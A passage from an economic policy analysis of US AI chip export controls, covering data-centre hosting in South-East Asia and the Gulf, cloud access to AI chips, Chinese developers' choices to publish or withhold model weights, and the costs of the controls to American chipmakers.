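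Imports explain much of the difference between the announced investment and what the host country gains. If a company spends $500 million on a data centre, including $350 million on foreign servers, the project adds at most $150 million to the host's output while it is being built. Approved investment also includes money that companies will spend later or never. Tax revenue depends on the concessions the government gave to attract the project. An analyst needs separate figures for local wages, local purchases and tax actually paid, because the headline figure doesn't break them out.

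Local developers may gain little computing power. If ByteDance leases most of Johor's capacity, Malaysian start-ups can't use that share. The US rule could incidentally help local firms if operators that lose Chinese tenants offer their spare chips at a discount. This benefit would last only as long as the existing chips remain useful, unless the operators can get licences for new ones.

Hosting could also give a country bargaining power, because its government has authority over machines on its territory. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins argue in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that this could help states without large AI companies or a large market impose their own rules on AI. Malaysia has not been able to use that authority against Washington. Johari told operators to comply with the US rules or not operate in the country. The United States controls the supply of new chips, and customers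 can rent in other countries, so the host has a weaker position than either.

### Where cloud companies offer AI chips

Lehdonvirta and colleagues also measured what computing power developers in each country could rent nearby. In October 2023 they listed every cloud region (a group of linked data centres near a named city) run by Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They recorded which of five Nvidia chips customers could use in each region, then interviewed ten experts about the results.

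They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the chips. China had 27 of these and the United States had 22, which together is almost as many as the rest of the world had. Eight American regions and one in the Netherlands offered the H100, then the newest chip, but none in China did.

The researchers call countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North", those with chips better suited to running finished models the "Compute South", and those with none "Compute Deserts". In their counts below, chips from the A100 (2020) onward are treated as training chips, and the V100 (2017) and older chips as better suited to running models.

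| Category | Best chip on offer | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute North | A100 or H100 | 17 | United States, China, Singapore, India |
| Compute South | V100 | 13 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil |
| Compute Desert | None | 9, plus all those without a cloud region | United Arab Emirates, Poland, Philippines |

Export controls explain why China had no H100s, but not why Brazil or Switzerland had only V100s. Experts suggested that new chips reach American sites first and that early demand there attracted further investment.

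The census has gaps that matter for South-East Asia. Like the hub counts described earlier, it doesn't measure how many chips each place has. It also excludes Google's own AI chips and all private clusters, which would include a data centre leased entirely to one tenant. And it predates most of the building in Johor, so its count of one Malaysian region with V100s is a baseline rather than a current figure. Repeating the census now would show whether three years of construction have given Malaysian developers better chips to rent.

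### How national caps would have worked

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have slowed Malaysia's boom much earlier. It put Malaysia in the middle tier, with a basic allowance equal to about 50,000 H100s. The cap applied only to new chips, and Malaysia's deputy trade minister expected no effect on existing data centres, according to *Liew* (2025) in The Sun.

The national cap would have severely restricted future data centres in Malaysia. The country's basic allowance of 50,000 H100s would draw about 63 megawatts, not counting cooling, at the rate of the Amazon system described earlier. That is less than 0.3 percent of the combined maximum demand of Malaysia's 117 approved data centres, which is about 23,500 megawatts. Many of those data centres will hold ordinary processors, which the comparison doesn't account for. American cloud companies could also have built outside the cap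 with their own authorisations, so Malaysia could have kept building, but mainly for them.

The cap would have changed nothing at first for a poorer country with few data centres, but it would have discouraged any investor who planned to build a large one. Because an agreement with Washington could double the cap, the government would also have had a reason to seek one years before its companies needed the extra chips.

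Allies in the middle tier risked losing data centres to allies without a cap. Poland, like Germany, is in the European Union and NATO, but Poland would have had a cap and Germany would not. Poland might not have reached its cap for years, since in 2023 it had no cloud region with AI chips. But a company choosing between Warsaw and Berlin for a large data centre would have had good reason to choose Berlin. Polish AI developers could then have rented computing power in Germany, so they would have lost less than Polish landowners, builders and tax authorities.

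### The Emirates, Saudi Arabia and India

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) has done better than Malaysia by negotiating. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of advanced Nvidia chips to the Emirati company G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, provided they met security and reporting requirements. On 10 July 2026 it let the UAE government and approved companies import such chips without licences, according to Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*. The approved companies include G42 and its subsidiary Core42, as well as Amazon, Apple and xAI for their operations in the UAE.

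The department's reasons were mostly military and financial. It cited decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's help during the American and Israeli strikes that began in February 2026, and Emirati investment in the United States worth over $1 trillion. In the 2023 census, none of the UAE's three cloud regions had AI chips. Malaysia hosted far more of its region's new capacity than any neighbour, but it was still on the list of risky destinations. These two cases suggest that a country's military and financial value to Washington matters more than its data centres.

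Ata's *Major US boost for UAE* reports that the UAE also became the first Arab state in the group of countries that US export rules call A:5. Membership is useful but doesn't guarantee access to chips. India has been in the group since 2018, but the Diffusion Rule still put it in the middle tier. Sales to any UAE buyer not on the approved list still need a licence, according to Holland & Knight's summary of the November rule. The approved companies therefore have an advantage over every other Emirati buyer, much as permit holders do in China.

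India has gained mostly from American decisions to drop or narrow restrictions. The end of the Diffusion Rule removed India's cap, and the November rule does not name India as a risky destination. In a February 2026 trade statement, the American and Indian governments promised more trade in AI chips but guaranteed no quantity. Saudi Arabia is in a weaker position than India because its buyers still need licences.

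### When Washington restricts the model instead

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. The department was apparently concerned about the models' skill at cyber attacks. Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

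A country can depend on foreign chips, foreign models or both. Chips keep working after a government stops the sale of new ones, so a country that loses its supply falls behind over several years. But a model that runs on its developer's computers can stop working for every customer at once. A hospital that had built its records system on one of Anthropic's two models would have had to find another model within days.

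Owning data centres would not have helped. Malaysia could fill data centres in Johor with licensed Nvidia chips and still be unable to run a model whose developer does not release the parameters. A country with almost no chips can use the best models in the world as long as their owners and the US government allow it. The directive also hurt American users, which gives Washington some reason not to repeat it in the same form. That reason would no longer apply if a developer could separate foreign from domestic customers.

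### What dependent countries can do

Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can control how they run and use models but cannot keep pace in training them. They estimate that the cost of a leading model grows two to three and a half times each year. At that rate, a budget that pays for a leading model today would cover only a quarter to a twelfth of one in two years. They recommend combining several measures because each leaves some vulnerability.

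| Response | Main cost | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Access agreement | Political concessions, investment, inspections | Washington can change the terms |
| Running models at home | Chips, electricity, staff | Supply of new chips and new models |
| Pooling with neighbours | A share of a large system | Foreign chips; the host's control over partners |
| Open-weight models | Free to download; hardware to run them | Future releases; weaker performance |
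| Chinese suppliers | Expensive systems, US penalties | Beijing's priorities; scarce supply |

An access agreement is the only response that could secure both the best chips and the best closed models. Singapore is trying to keep that option open, and its prime minister has offered to help the United States check companies there. The June directive applied to allies too, so relying on goodwill alone is risky. An agreement would protect a country better if it set a notice period and let existing users keep a model while officials review it.

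Running an open-weight model domestically costs much less than training one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes when stored at eight bits each. That fits in the memory of 20 Nvidia H200 chips, so three eight-chip servers are enough. At about $300,000 each, they cost around $900,000. A national service would need many copies of the model, because each can answer only a limited number of people at a time, but a government could afford one copy for its most important work. Once the government has downloaded the model, nobody abroad can switch it off.

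In some fields, such a government gives up more than the general lag between open-weight and closed models suggests. British and American government testers had K3 attack a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to get through. It finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. That difference matters to a country that wants AI to test its own defences. However, the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get their full ability either. The supply of new open-weight models is also uncertain, because the US rule that stranded projects in Indonesia has left Moonshot with less computing power to train K3's successors.

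Pooling money makes expensive systems affordable but doesn't change who makes the chips. A leading AI supercomputer cost $7 billion in March 2025, so ten countries could have bought one for $700 million each. If the cost had kept growing 1.9-fold a year, as it had before, each share would have been about $1.3 billion a year later. The members would also have to agree on where to put the supercomputer, and the host could cut off the others. In South-East Asia, the former Malaysian deputy trade minister Ong Kian Ming wants governments to approach Washington together. That would require little spending, but the governments are also rivals. The Philippines, which isn't among the countries that now need licences, could win projects that its neighbours lose.

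Malaysia has already seen how hard it is to turn to China for AI chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would be the first outside China to use a class of Huawei's AI chips and servers in a national project, then withdrew her remarks about Huawei the next day, CNA reported. A week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules. Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. Supply may be a bigger obstacle than American pressure, since Huawei cannot make enough chips for its Chinese customers. For a Malaysian buyer to get any, Beijing would have to allow exports while DeepSeek was still waiting for its order.

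## Whether developers release or withhold their models

A government can run Kimi K3 on its own servers because Moonshot published the model's weights (its trained parameters). Moonshot has no obligation to publish the weights of its next model. A shortage of computing power gives a developer reasons both to publish its weights and to withhold them, so we can't predict from theory alone whether restricting computing power will make AI more or less open.

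### Why a developer short of chips might publish

Answering users' requests takes a lot of chips, and a developer that publishes its weights lets other people supply them. According to Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA*, the financial company Revolut had 2,000 engineers programming with Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 on Revolut's own servers, using none of Zhipu's chips. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that limited access to chips makes it hard for Chinese developers to serve users while training their next models. Publishing also brings start-ups attention, which helps them find investors and staff.

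Releasing a model can bring in money too. Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, gets a share of the revenue when Amazon's cloud customers use GLM-5.3, according to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026). Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3.1 Pro lets anyone use and modify the model. But a company that sells access to it and has revenue above $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. If those agreements include a fee, Moonshot can earn money when its model runs on chips it could not legally import.

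Outside developers may also improve a published model at their own expense. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official American and Chinese releases on a public leaderboard with 1,792 versions that other people had adapted from such models. The best of the adapted versions repeatedly matched or beat the official ones, especially among small models. Some of this advantage probably comes from chance, since the best of 1,792 entries will tend to outscore the best of 189, and from people tuning their models to the tests.

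Published weights also reassure foreign users, who might hesitate to send their data to a Chinese company or to build a product on a service that either government could cut off. Chipmakers can also adapt their systems to a published model. Huawei announced that its newest systems could run Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

### Why the same shortage might lead it to close

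A developer that publishes its weights allows other companies to sell the same model. Suppose that after training, a developer has enough chips to process 10 trillion fragments of text a month, at a cost of $1 per million. As the only seller, it can charge $3 per million and earn $20 million a month above its costs. If it publishes the weights, competition pushes the price down to $1.20, and it earns only $2 million. A 10 percent royalty on other companies' sales would make up the other $18 million only if those companies processed 150 trillion fragments a month, 15 times what the developer can process itself.

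Losing half its chips would make publishing more attractive to this developer, because it would give up only $9 million, which royalties on 75 trillion fragments would cover. But a general shortage would probably raise the price of exclusive access. At $5 per million fragments instead of $3, publishing would cost the developer $19 million a month even with half the chips. The effect of a restriction therefore depends on how far prices rise and whether foreign hosts have chips to spare. A start-up that must pay for its chips in advance may also be unable to wait for royalties.

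ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* attributes Chinese developers' decision to begin closing some of their models in spring 2026 mainly to a lack of money. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu, compared with about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese government praised open source in its policy documents but did not pay for it, and ChinaTalk doubted that it would spend the billions needed. Export controls contribute by making computing power more expensive, but Chinese developers would have less money than their American rivals even if they could buy any chip.

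### What happened around US policy events

Jin and colleagues offer the most detailed evidence that restrictions and openness are connected. They combined Chinese policy documents, a database of open-model releases, research papers, US patents and activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In their main test, they counted "forks", copies of a project (a "repository") that programmers make in their own GitHub accounts.

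The researchers counted weekly forks around four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. Forks of large language model repositories rose by 0.143 a week per repository in the group they associate with China, compared with 0.012 in the American group. The difference was largest around the controls that directly limited access to advanced chips. The researchers also compared these repositories with others unrelated to language models, to remove changes that affected all programming.

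Chinese research also moved towards methods that save computing power. After the October 2022 controls, papers on subjects such as compressing models and running them on small devices increased more in China than in the United States. Researchers in both countries mentioned Chinese open models at broadly similar rates. Company researchers used models from both countries, with a slight preference for those from their own.

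By contrast, US patent applications and granted patents often named American models such as Llama and ChatGPT but hardly ever named Qwen or DeepSeek. Jin and colleagues suspect that companies use Chinese models without admitting it in legal documents. One supporting case is Cursor, an American coding company that revealed, after long speculation, that it had built its Composer 2 model partly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Thorbecke in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*. But part of the gap has a simpler explanation, which is that US patent applications normally become public 18 months after filing, so most of those written after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 could not have appeared before July 2026.

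### Did the restrictions cause the openness?

The researchers claim only an association. They write that the pattern is consistent with restrictions making open models more valuable, and that restrictions "may" shape how AI develops.

Chinese policy favoured openness well before October 2022. The 2015 "Internet Plus" strategy encouraged open collaboration, and the 2021 five-year plan made open source part of national digital strategy. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called on countries to encourage "open source and openness", a phrase that Webster traces to China's 2017 AI plan. Being behind competitors may do more than a chip shortage to explain why developers release their models. A developer with a weaker model has trouble selling it and can win users by giving it away. Meta released its Llama models when it had plenty of chips, so a shortage isn't necessary for a developer to choose openness.

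Forks may also have risen for reasons other than the controls. DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, little more than three weeks after that month's controls, and a popular new model attracts forks with or without new rules. The researchers used the week before each event as their baseline, and for the controls of 7 October 2022 that week fell during China's National Day holiday. Forks in China would probably have risen anyway when programmers returned to work. The comparison with other repositories should correct for much of the holiday effect, but the figures of 0.143 and 0.012 are for language-model repositories alone.

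Location is a bigger problem. Jin and colleagues inferred it from the time of day, assigning forks in the first 18 hours of the day to China and those in the last six to the United States. GitHub's public records use Coordinated Universal Time, so the Chinese group also includes the working day in Europe and India and the morning on the American east coast. If forks had risen equally in every hour, the Chinese group would have gained three times as much as the American one because it covers three times as many hours. It gained 12 times as much, so the unequal split probably doesn't explain the whole difference, but the result is weak evidence about China in particular.

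A fork also takes only a few seconds to make and usually copies code and instructions, not the model's weights. It shows that a programmer was interested, but not that anyone built something useful or that Chinese models improved.

The findings on research have a similar problem, because they compare the number of efficiency papers rather than their share of all AI papers. Suppose China and the United States each publish 1,000 AI papers, 10 percent of them on efficiency. If China's output grows to 3,000 papers and the United States' to 2,000, China will publish 100 more efficiency papers even if neither country changes its priorities. China's total output of AI papers did grow faster, so an analyst should check whether the share on efficiency rose.

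### What Chinese developers published in 2026

Some of China's best models in 2026 remained closed, while others became available to download within two weeks of their launch.

| Model | Launch in 2026 | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus | Spring | Kept closed at launch |
| Zhipu's GLM-5-Turbo | Spring | Kept closed at launch |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 16 July | Published after 11 days |
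| Zhipu's GLM-5.3 | By early October | Published after two weeks |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 October | Published after 12 days |
| Zhipu's GLM-5.4 | 23 November | Promised without a date |

Chang (2026) gives the release date for Kimi K3's weights in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics*. Moonshot kept to almost the same schedule for its next model, although it had run short of computing power in July and October. It also needs revenue. According to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026), it passed $1 billion in annualised income in August, was aiming for $2 billion by the end of 2026, and planned to sell shares in Hong Kong in early 2027.

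Scarcity of computing power does not seem to be enough by itself to make developers close their models. Alibaba closed some of its models earlier than Moonshot, even though it owns far more computing power than Moonshot, which rents what it trains on. Alibaba runs a cloud business, so a closed model brings customers to its own data centres. Its decisions matter a great deal for openness worldwide, since Thorbecke reports that its Qwen models account for more than half of all downloads of open models. She argues that China could lose more by giving up this position than by maintaining it.

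Zhipu offers the best evidence of a retreat from open release. It published GLM-5.3 under tighter terms than its earlier models, requiring a security review from providers with revenue above $10 billion. It then began selling GLM-5.4 to all its coding subscribers four days after the US rule on remote access took effect, but said only that it planned to release the weights "responsibly" after more work on security. Xataka suspects that Zhipu is using safety as a reason to charge for a model that people already want.

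A shortage of chips fits the timing, but Yicai reports that Zhipu raised many subscribers' usage allowance for GLM-5.4 to 1.5 times the normal amount. A company very short of computing power would be unlikely to do this unless the new model was much cheaper to run or the company badly wanted to attract customers. Zhipu also published the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash on the day it launched, so it may be settling on a mixed approach of charging for its best models at first and giving away the smaller ones.

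Delays can reduce the supply of open models even if no developer changes its release policy. Reuters reported in late November that Moonshot's Kimi K4 might not appear until about the middle of 2027, partly because of limits on computing power and partly because American developers had made their models harder to copy. An analyst who counted new open models in early 2027 would then find fewer and might wrongly conclude that Moonshot had become less open.

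### Beijing's own controls on weights

The Chinese government could also stop companies from publishing their models. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of controlled exports. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes limits based on 10²⁶ training operations, two trillion parameters or a place among the world's ten best models. Companies could still let foreigners use models through websites and apps without releasing the weights.

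Accounts differ on which large models the draft would cover. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*, the draft would restrict models that both exceed a technical limit and were trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or the public. Shivam describes the two conditions as separate grounds for control, in which case the rules could cover a three-trillion-parameter model trained only on public web pages.

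China's draft export controls would restrict open models less than their thresholds suggest. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain, and companies could go ahead with exports involving open-source development once they had registered them. Companies might therefore be able to publish models after filing a form, although officials would know about each release in advance and could ask the company to wait.

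A temporary registration requirement took effect immediately. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that it covers exports that had begun but were not complete, and that it is unclear what counts as exporting a model. Nineteen days after the requirement took effect, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. The draft did not prevent that release, but it could explain hesitation over later ones. Beijing proposed the draft a month before the US rule, so a developer that withheld a large model in late November might have been responding to either government.

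### How the United States has treated open and closed weights

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 covered exports of model weights as well as chips. Developers would have needed a licence to export the weights of closed models whose training took at least 10²⁶ operations, with an exception for companies based in the United States' closest partners. The Bureau of Industry and Security exempted weights that anyone could download, because it judged that, for the time being, the benefits of publishing them outweighed the risks. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open ones, since controlling them would achieve little.

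Under this design, an American developer could have avoided the licence by publishing its model to the whole world, including China. And if a Chinese developer had published a very strong model, BIS's control would have stopped applying to any weaker American one. BIS dropped the rule before these side effects could influence publication much.

American developers also withhold information to avoid helping rivals. They have made the reasoning steps behind a model's answers harder to see, including for ordinary customers and researchers. Tom's Hardware describes this as another obstacle to distillation. Export controls may have encouraged this secrecy, because copying saves computing power and so is more useful to developers that have little of it. But developers would want to protect their methods from competitors anyway, and nobody has measured how much the controls contributed. Greater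 secrecy can also lead rivals to copy other models instead. Reuters' source said that Moonshot had turned to distilling models from Google and Meta as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to copy.

The American industry is divided over openness, largely along commercial lines. Anthropic and OpenAI want the government to restrict Chinese open models on security grounds, while Nvidia and Microsoft signed a joint letter supporting open development. This account comes from Global Times' *Behind the open-source fight, China has already found solid footing*, which attributes much of it to the New York Times. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an interest in the dispute, but it is right about the incentives. Nvidia and Microsoft sell chips and cloud services to people who run open models, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI lose customers to those models.

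The US government has also begun to promote open models. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged developers to produce them, and the Department of Energy has since started its Genesis Open Models Initiative, which Jin and colleagues describe as a sign of growing interest in open weights for scientific research. Such programmes could offset some of the secrecy among American companies if they lead to models that scientists choose over Qwen or DeepSeek. Training those models would require chips, so the programmes would compete for computing power with the companies the government hopes to influence.

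### Telling a change in openness from a change in marketing

"Open" has become a political slogan as well as a description of software. ChinaTalk quotes a commentary in the Communist Party newspaper People's Daily that calls China's whole development path "open-source" modernisation. How often officials or companies use the word therefore shows little about what people can download.

Comparing the best model a developer sells with the best one it has published is a better measure of openness than counting its published models. Suppose a company publishes four models in 2026, including its best, which scores 50 on a combined test. In 2027 it publishes 12 models, the best of which scores 52, but it also sells a closed model that scores 60. The number of published models has tripled even though the company now withholds its strongest one.

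The published version may also differ from what the developer could have released. Moonshot removed data about cyber attacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. By Moonshot's own measurements, this reduced the model's score on a security test to 81 percent, from 90.5 percent for a version without the safeguards. This limits what users receive, but Moonshot disclosed it, and it has a safety purpose that a shortage of chips would not explain.

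Analysts should also record the delay between a model's launch and the release of its weights, and the licence terms for companies that want to sell access to it. They should not count a promise to release weights as a release. If a developer has said nothing about releasing them, that isn't evidence that it is withholding them until its usual delay has passed. GLM-5.3's weights came out two weeks after launch, and the same delay for GLM-5.4 would have run until 7 December.

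Comparing developers that rented foreign chips with those that owned theirs would help identify the cause here too. If delays grow mainly among renters after November 2026, the US rule is a likely cause. If they grow mainly for models with more than two trillion parameters, regardless of who owns the chips, China's proposed export controls are a better explanation.

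## Sales, competition and growth in the restricting country and beyond

When the US government stops a company from selling chips to China, how much money the company loses depends on whether somebody else will buy the chips. Estimates of the damage to American chip companies vary widely, partly because researchers studied different restrictions and partly because some measured past losses while others simulated future ones.

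### What suppliers lost when their customers went on a blacklist

*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined what happened to American companies after BIS put one of their Chinese customers on an export blacklist. It covered 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, involving 156 American suppliers. In the 20 days after the announcement, the supplier's shares fell about 2.5 percent more than expected from how they normally moved with the market. That cost the average supplier $857 million in market value, or about $130 billion for all 156.

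The $130 billion fall in market value covers blacklistings over 12 years and in many industries. *Collateral Damage*, a memo from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrongly attributes all of it to the chip controls of 7 October 2022. The memo's other evidence is more relevant to those controls. An index of the 30 largest American-listed chip companies fell 8 percent after the October 2022 announcement and later recovered. A fall in market value is also different from a year's lost sales, because a share price reflects the profits investors expect over many years, including any they fear losing to future restrictions.

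Crosignani and colleagues also compared the suppliers' accounts with those of similar American companies that exported to China but had no blacklisted customers. Over the next three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 7.1 percent relative to the other companies. Operating profit fell by about a quarter of its average. Banks gave the suppliers fewer term loans, charged them more interest and lent for shorter periods. The researchers found no reliable fall in investment in buildings and equipment, and did not measure research spending.

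These estimates may be slightly too high because the sample behind the main results favours suppliers with more to lose. The researchers left out 16 of 145 cases because the customer's first blacklisting was not the one that hurt the supplier's share price most. They report similar but less precise results when they include every case.

The losses were so large partly because the suppliers also pulled back from Chinese customers that BIS had not blacklisted. They dropped 50 to 75 percent more of these customers than they otherwise would have and signed up far fewer new ones. The distributors who told neoclouds to drop all their Chinese tenants in November 2026 showed similar caution. The suppliers also failed to make up for these losses with new customers in the United States or allied countries within three years.

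### Whether lost sales mean less research

Chip companies pay for research largely out of revenue, so critics of the controls fear a "death spiral", in which lower sales lead to less research, worse products and lower sales again. A separate CSIS study of this question, *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, covers the 30 companies in the chip index in September 2024. The researcher used managers' statements to investors to sort the companies into those the controls had affected and those they had not.

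In the two years after October 2022, the affected companies raised their research spending by 68 percent compared with the previous two years. The others raised theirs by 27 percent. After the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019, both groups had increased research spending by about 30 percent. Patent filings grew by 21 percent among the companies that the Huawei listing affected and by 12 percent among the rest. (It was too early to count patents for the 2022 controls.)

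The study gives good evidence that research at these companies did not collapse, but it can't show that the controls did no harm. The October 2022 rules covered AI chips and the machines that make them, so the affected companies were the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Their research spending might have risen by 80 percent without the controls. CSIS acknowledges the boom and government subsidies as possible explanations.

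The averages also give every company equal weight, so one unusual company can change them a lot. If four companies each raised research spending by 40 percent and a fifth raised it by 180 percent, the average increase would be 68 percent. Because the study uses the index as it stood two years after the controls, it would miss any company that had shrunk enough to drop out.

### A simulation of losing the whole Chinese market

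*Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025) estimates that American companies would lose about $77 billion in sales in the first year if they stopped all chip sales to China. The report, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, argues for keeping controls to a minimum. Much of its data comes from the industry association SIA, whose members want to sell to China.

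Long arrives at the $77 billion by assuming that American companies lose all their chip sales to China and find no other buyers. China bought $151.3 billion of chips in 2024, and American companies supplied 50.7 percent of them, or $76.7 billion. Long then divides the lost sales among other countries' companies in proportion to their existing shares of the world market for each type of chip.

| Companies based in | Sales gained from American companies | Share of the total |
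|---|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6 billion | 27% |
| European Union | $15.3 billion | 20% |
| Taiwan | $14.1 billion | 18% |
| Japan | $12.3 billion | 16% |
| Mainland China | $9.1 billion | 12% |
| Elsewhere | $5.3 billion | 7% |

The split between countries is much less certain than the table suggests. Long assumes that American companies supply half of each type of chip China buys, although they have only about a quarter of the world market for memory. If American companies supplied a quarter of China's memory chips, South Korean companies would gain about $8 billion from memory instead of $16 billion. The 12 percent for Chinese companies could easily be too low, since Beijing would probably steer buyers towards domestic suppliers.

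The simulation also assumes that the United States would not extend its controls to foreign products made with American technology, although it already does so for advanced chips. In Long's scenario, Samsung could replace American companies' sales of ordinary memory, but under the present controls it couldn't legally replace Nvidia's best processors.

Long assumes that American companies would keep spending 17.7 percent of their revenue on research, so losing $77 billion of revenue would cut research spending by about $14 billion a year, or 24 percent. This cut follows directly from the assumption, but companies might instead protect research by paying smaller dividends or borrowing, or cut it by a larger percentage than their sales fell.

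None of these figures applies directly to the controls now in force, which do not restrict most ordinary chips. The $77 billion figure is for a policy that the United States has not adopted. Long includes a milder case in which blacklisting costs American companies 10 percent of their Chinese sales, or $7.7 billion, but the 10 percent is also an assumption.

### Who has sold to China instead

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a working paper from the European Commission's research centre, uses trade records to examine how exports have changed under the actual controls. It covers monthly exports from the United States, the European Union and five Asian economies between January 2017 and August 2024. It compares sales of controlled products to China with sales of the same products to other countries, and with sales of other chip-industry products to China. These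 comparisons remove the effect of a worldwide boom in one product or a general rise in China's demand for chip products.

The controls reduced US chip exports to China by 21 percent. American exports of chipmaking equipment showed no statistically significant change, but other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The European Union's rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent. Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment fell, which researchers attribute to its close ties with the American industry.

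Other countries' chip exports rose at first, then fell after about eight months. Unlike in Long's simulation, the sales that American chipmakers lost did not simply move to foreign rivals. The difference between chips and equipment makes sense because several countries sold equipment that was not yet under equally strict controls, while few companies could offer a substitute for Nvidia's chips.

Trade records do not show the seller's nationality. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so when Nvidia loses a sale, Taiwan's exports may fall rather than America's. The product categories also mix controlled chips with ordinary ones, so exports of the controlled chips could have fallen by much more than 21 percent.

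Some of the surge in equipment sales was probably stockpiling. Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to introduce their own equipment controls during 2023, which gave Chinese factories a reason to buy early. Sales were still elevated when the data ended in August 2024, but early purchases could reduce later sales, so a European equipment maker's gain over two years may not be a permanent gain in market share.

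Retaliation causes further losses, which are also easy to exaggerate. In May 2023, China banned the American memory maker Micron from some infrastructure projects. According to CSIS's memo, this probably contributed to a 49 percent fall in Micron's revenue that financial year. But the financial year had begun in September 2022, and memory prices were already falling steeply before the ban, so the ban can explain only a small part of the fall in revenue.

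### Why a shortage changes the cost

A company that can sell every chip it makes loses little when one market closes. Suppose a chipmaker expected to sell $10 billion of chips to China at a 75 percent gross margin, which is close to Nvidia's. If nobody else wants the chips and the company doesn't make them, it loses $7.5 billion of profit. If other buyers will take them at a 5 percent discount, it loses only $500 million.

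Nvidia's latest results suggest that it is much closer to the second case. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter ending 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Total revenue was 103 percent higher than a year earlier. Its gross margin was 74.8 percent, almost the same as in the previous quarter, so it was not cutting prices heavily to find buyers.

These results predate the November rule on remote access and include chips sold to data centres abroad that served Chinese customers, so the company's forecast is more useful. Nvidia expects revenue of about $130 billion next quarter without selling any data-centre processors to China, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Momentum Is Real'* reports that Colette Kress, its interim chief executive, told investors she expected the company to do well despite the new controls because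 demand far exceeded supply. She also forecast growth of about 75 percent in the following financial year.

Kress has an interest in reassuring investors, and a forecast is weaker evidence than a result. Nvidia also expects its gross margin to fall to between 71 and 72 percent next quarter. It had given the same guidance three months earlier, so the expected fall is not necessarily a sign that the November rule is forcing the company to accept lower prices.

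The chip shortage may end before the controls do. By the end of October, Nvidia had committed to buying $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, up from $279 billion three months earlier, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). Nvidia expects $203 billion of that to fall due in its next financial year. If demand for AI weakened, it would have large quantities of chips to sell and one fewer large market to sell them in.

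A closed market can also create a competitor. While Nvidia is absent, Chinese developers are adapting their software to Huawei's chips, and Huawei can spend the revenue from its sales on developing better ones. Suppose the chipmaker in the example gives up $500 million a year for three years, until the shortage ends. It could then have earned $7.5 billion a year in China, but its former customers no longer need its chips. Over the next five years it loses $37.5 billion, 25 times as much as during the shortage, and the new competitor may also take customers in other countries.

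Only part of that later loss would be due to the US controls. Nvidia might have lost the market anyway, because Beijing limits imports itself and has long planned to build a domestic chip industry. If Nvidia would have had a 20 percent chance of keeping all its Chinese customers without the controls, and an 80 percent chance of losing them all, the expected loss from the controls would be $7.5 billion of the $37.5 billion. That is still five times the loss during the shortage. Nvidia's record sales are therefore weak evidence about whether the controls will prove expensive.

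Other suppliers are more exposed than Nvidia to lost Chinese sales. In its memo, CSIS expected Qualcomm to lose more than $10 billion of revenue in 2024 because Huawei had started using Chinese processors in its phones. Qualcomm had no obvious alternative buyer for those chips, because they were not in short supply as Nvidia's data-centre chips are.

### Who gets the chips that China does not

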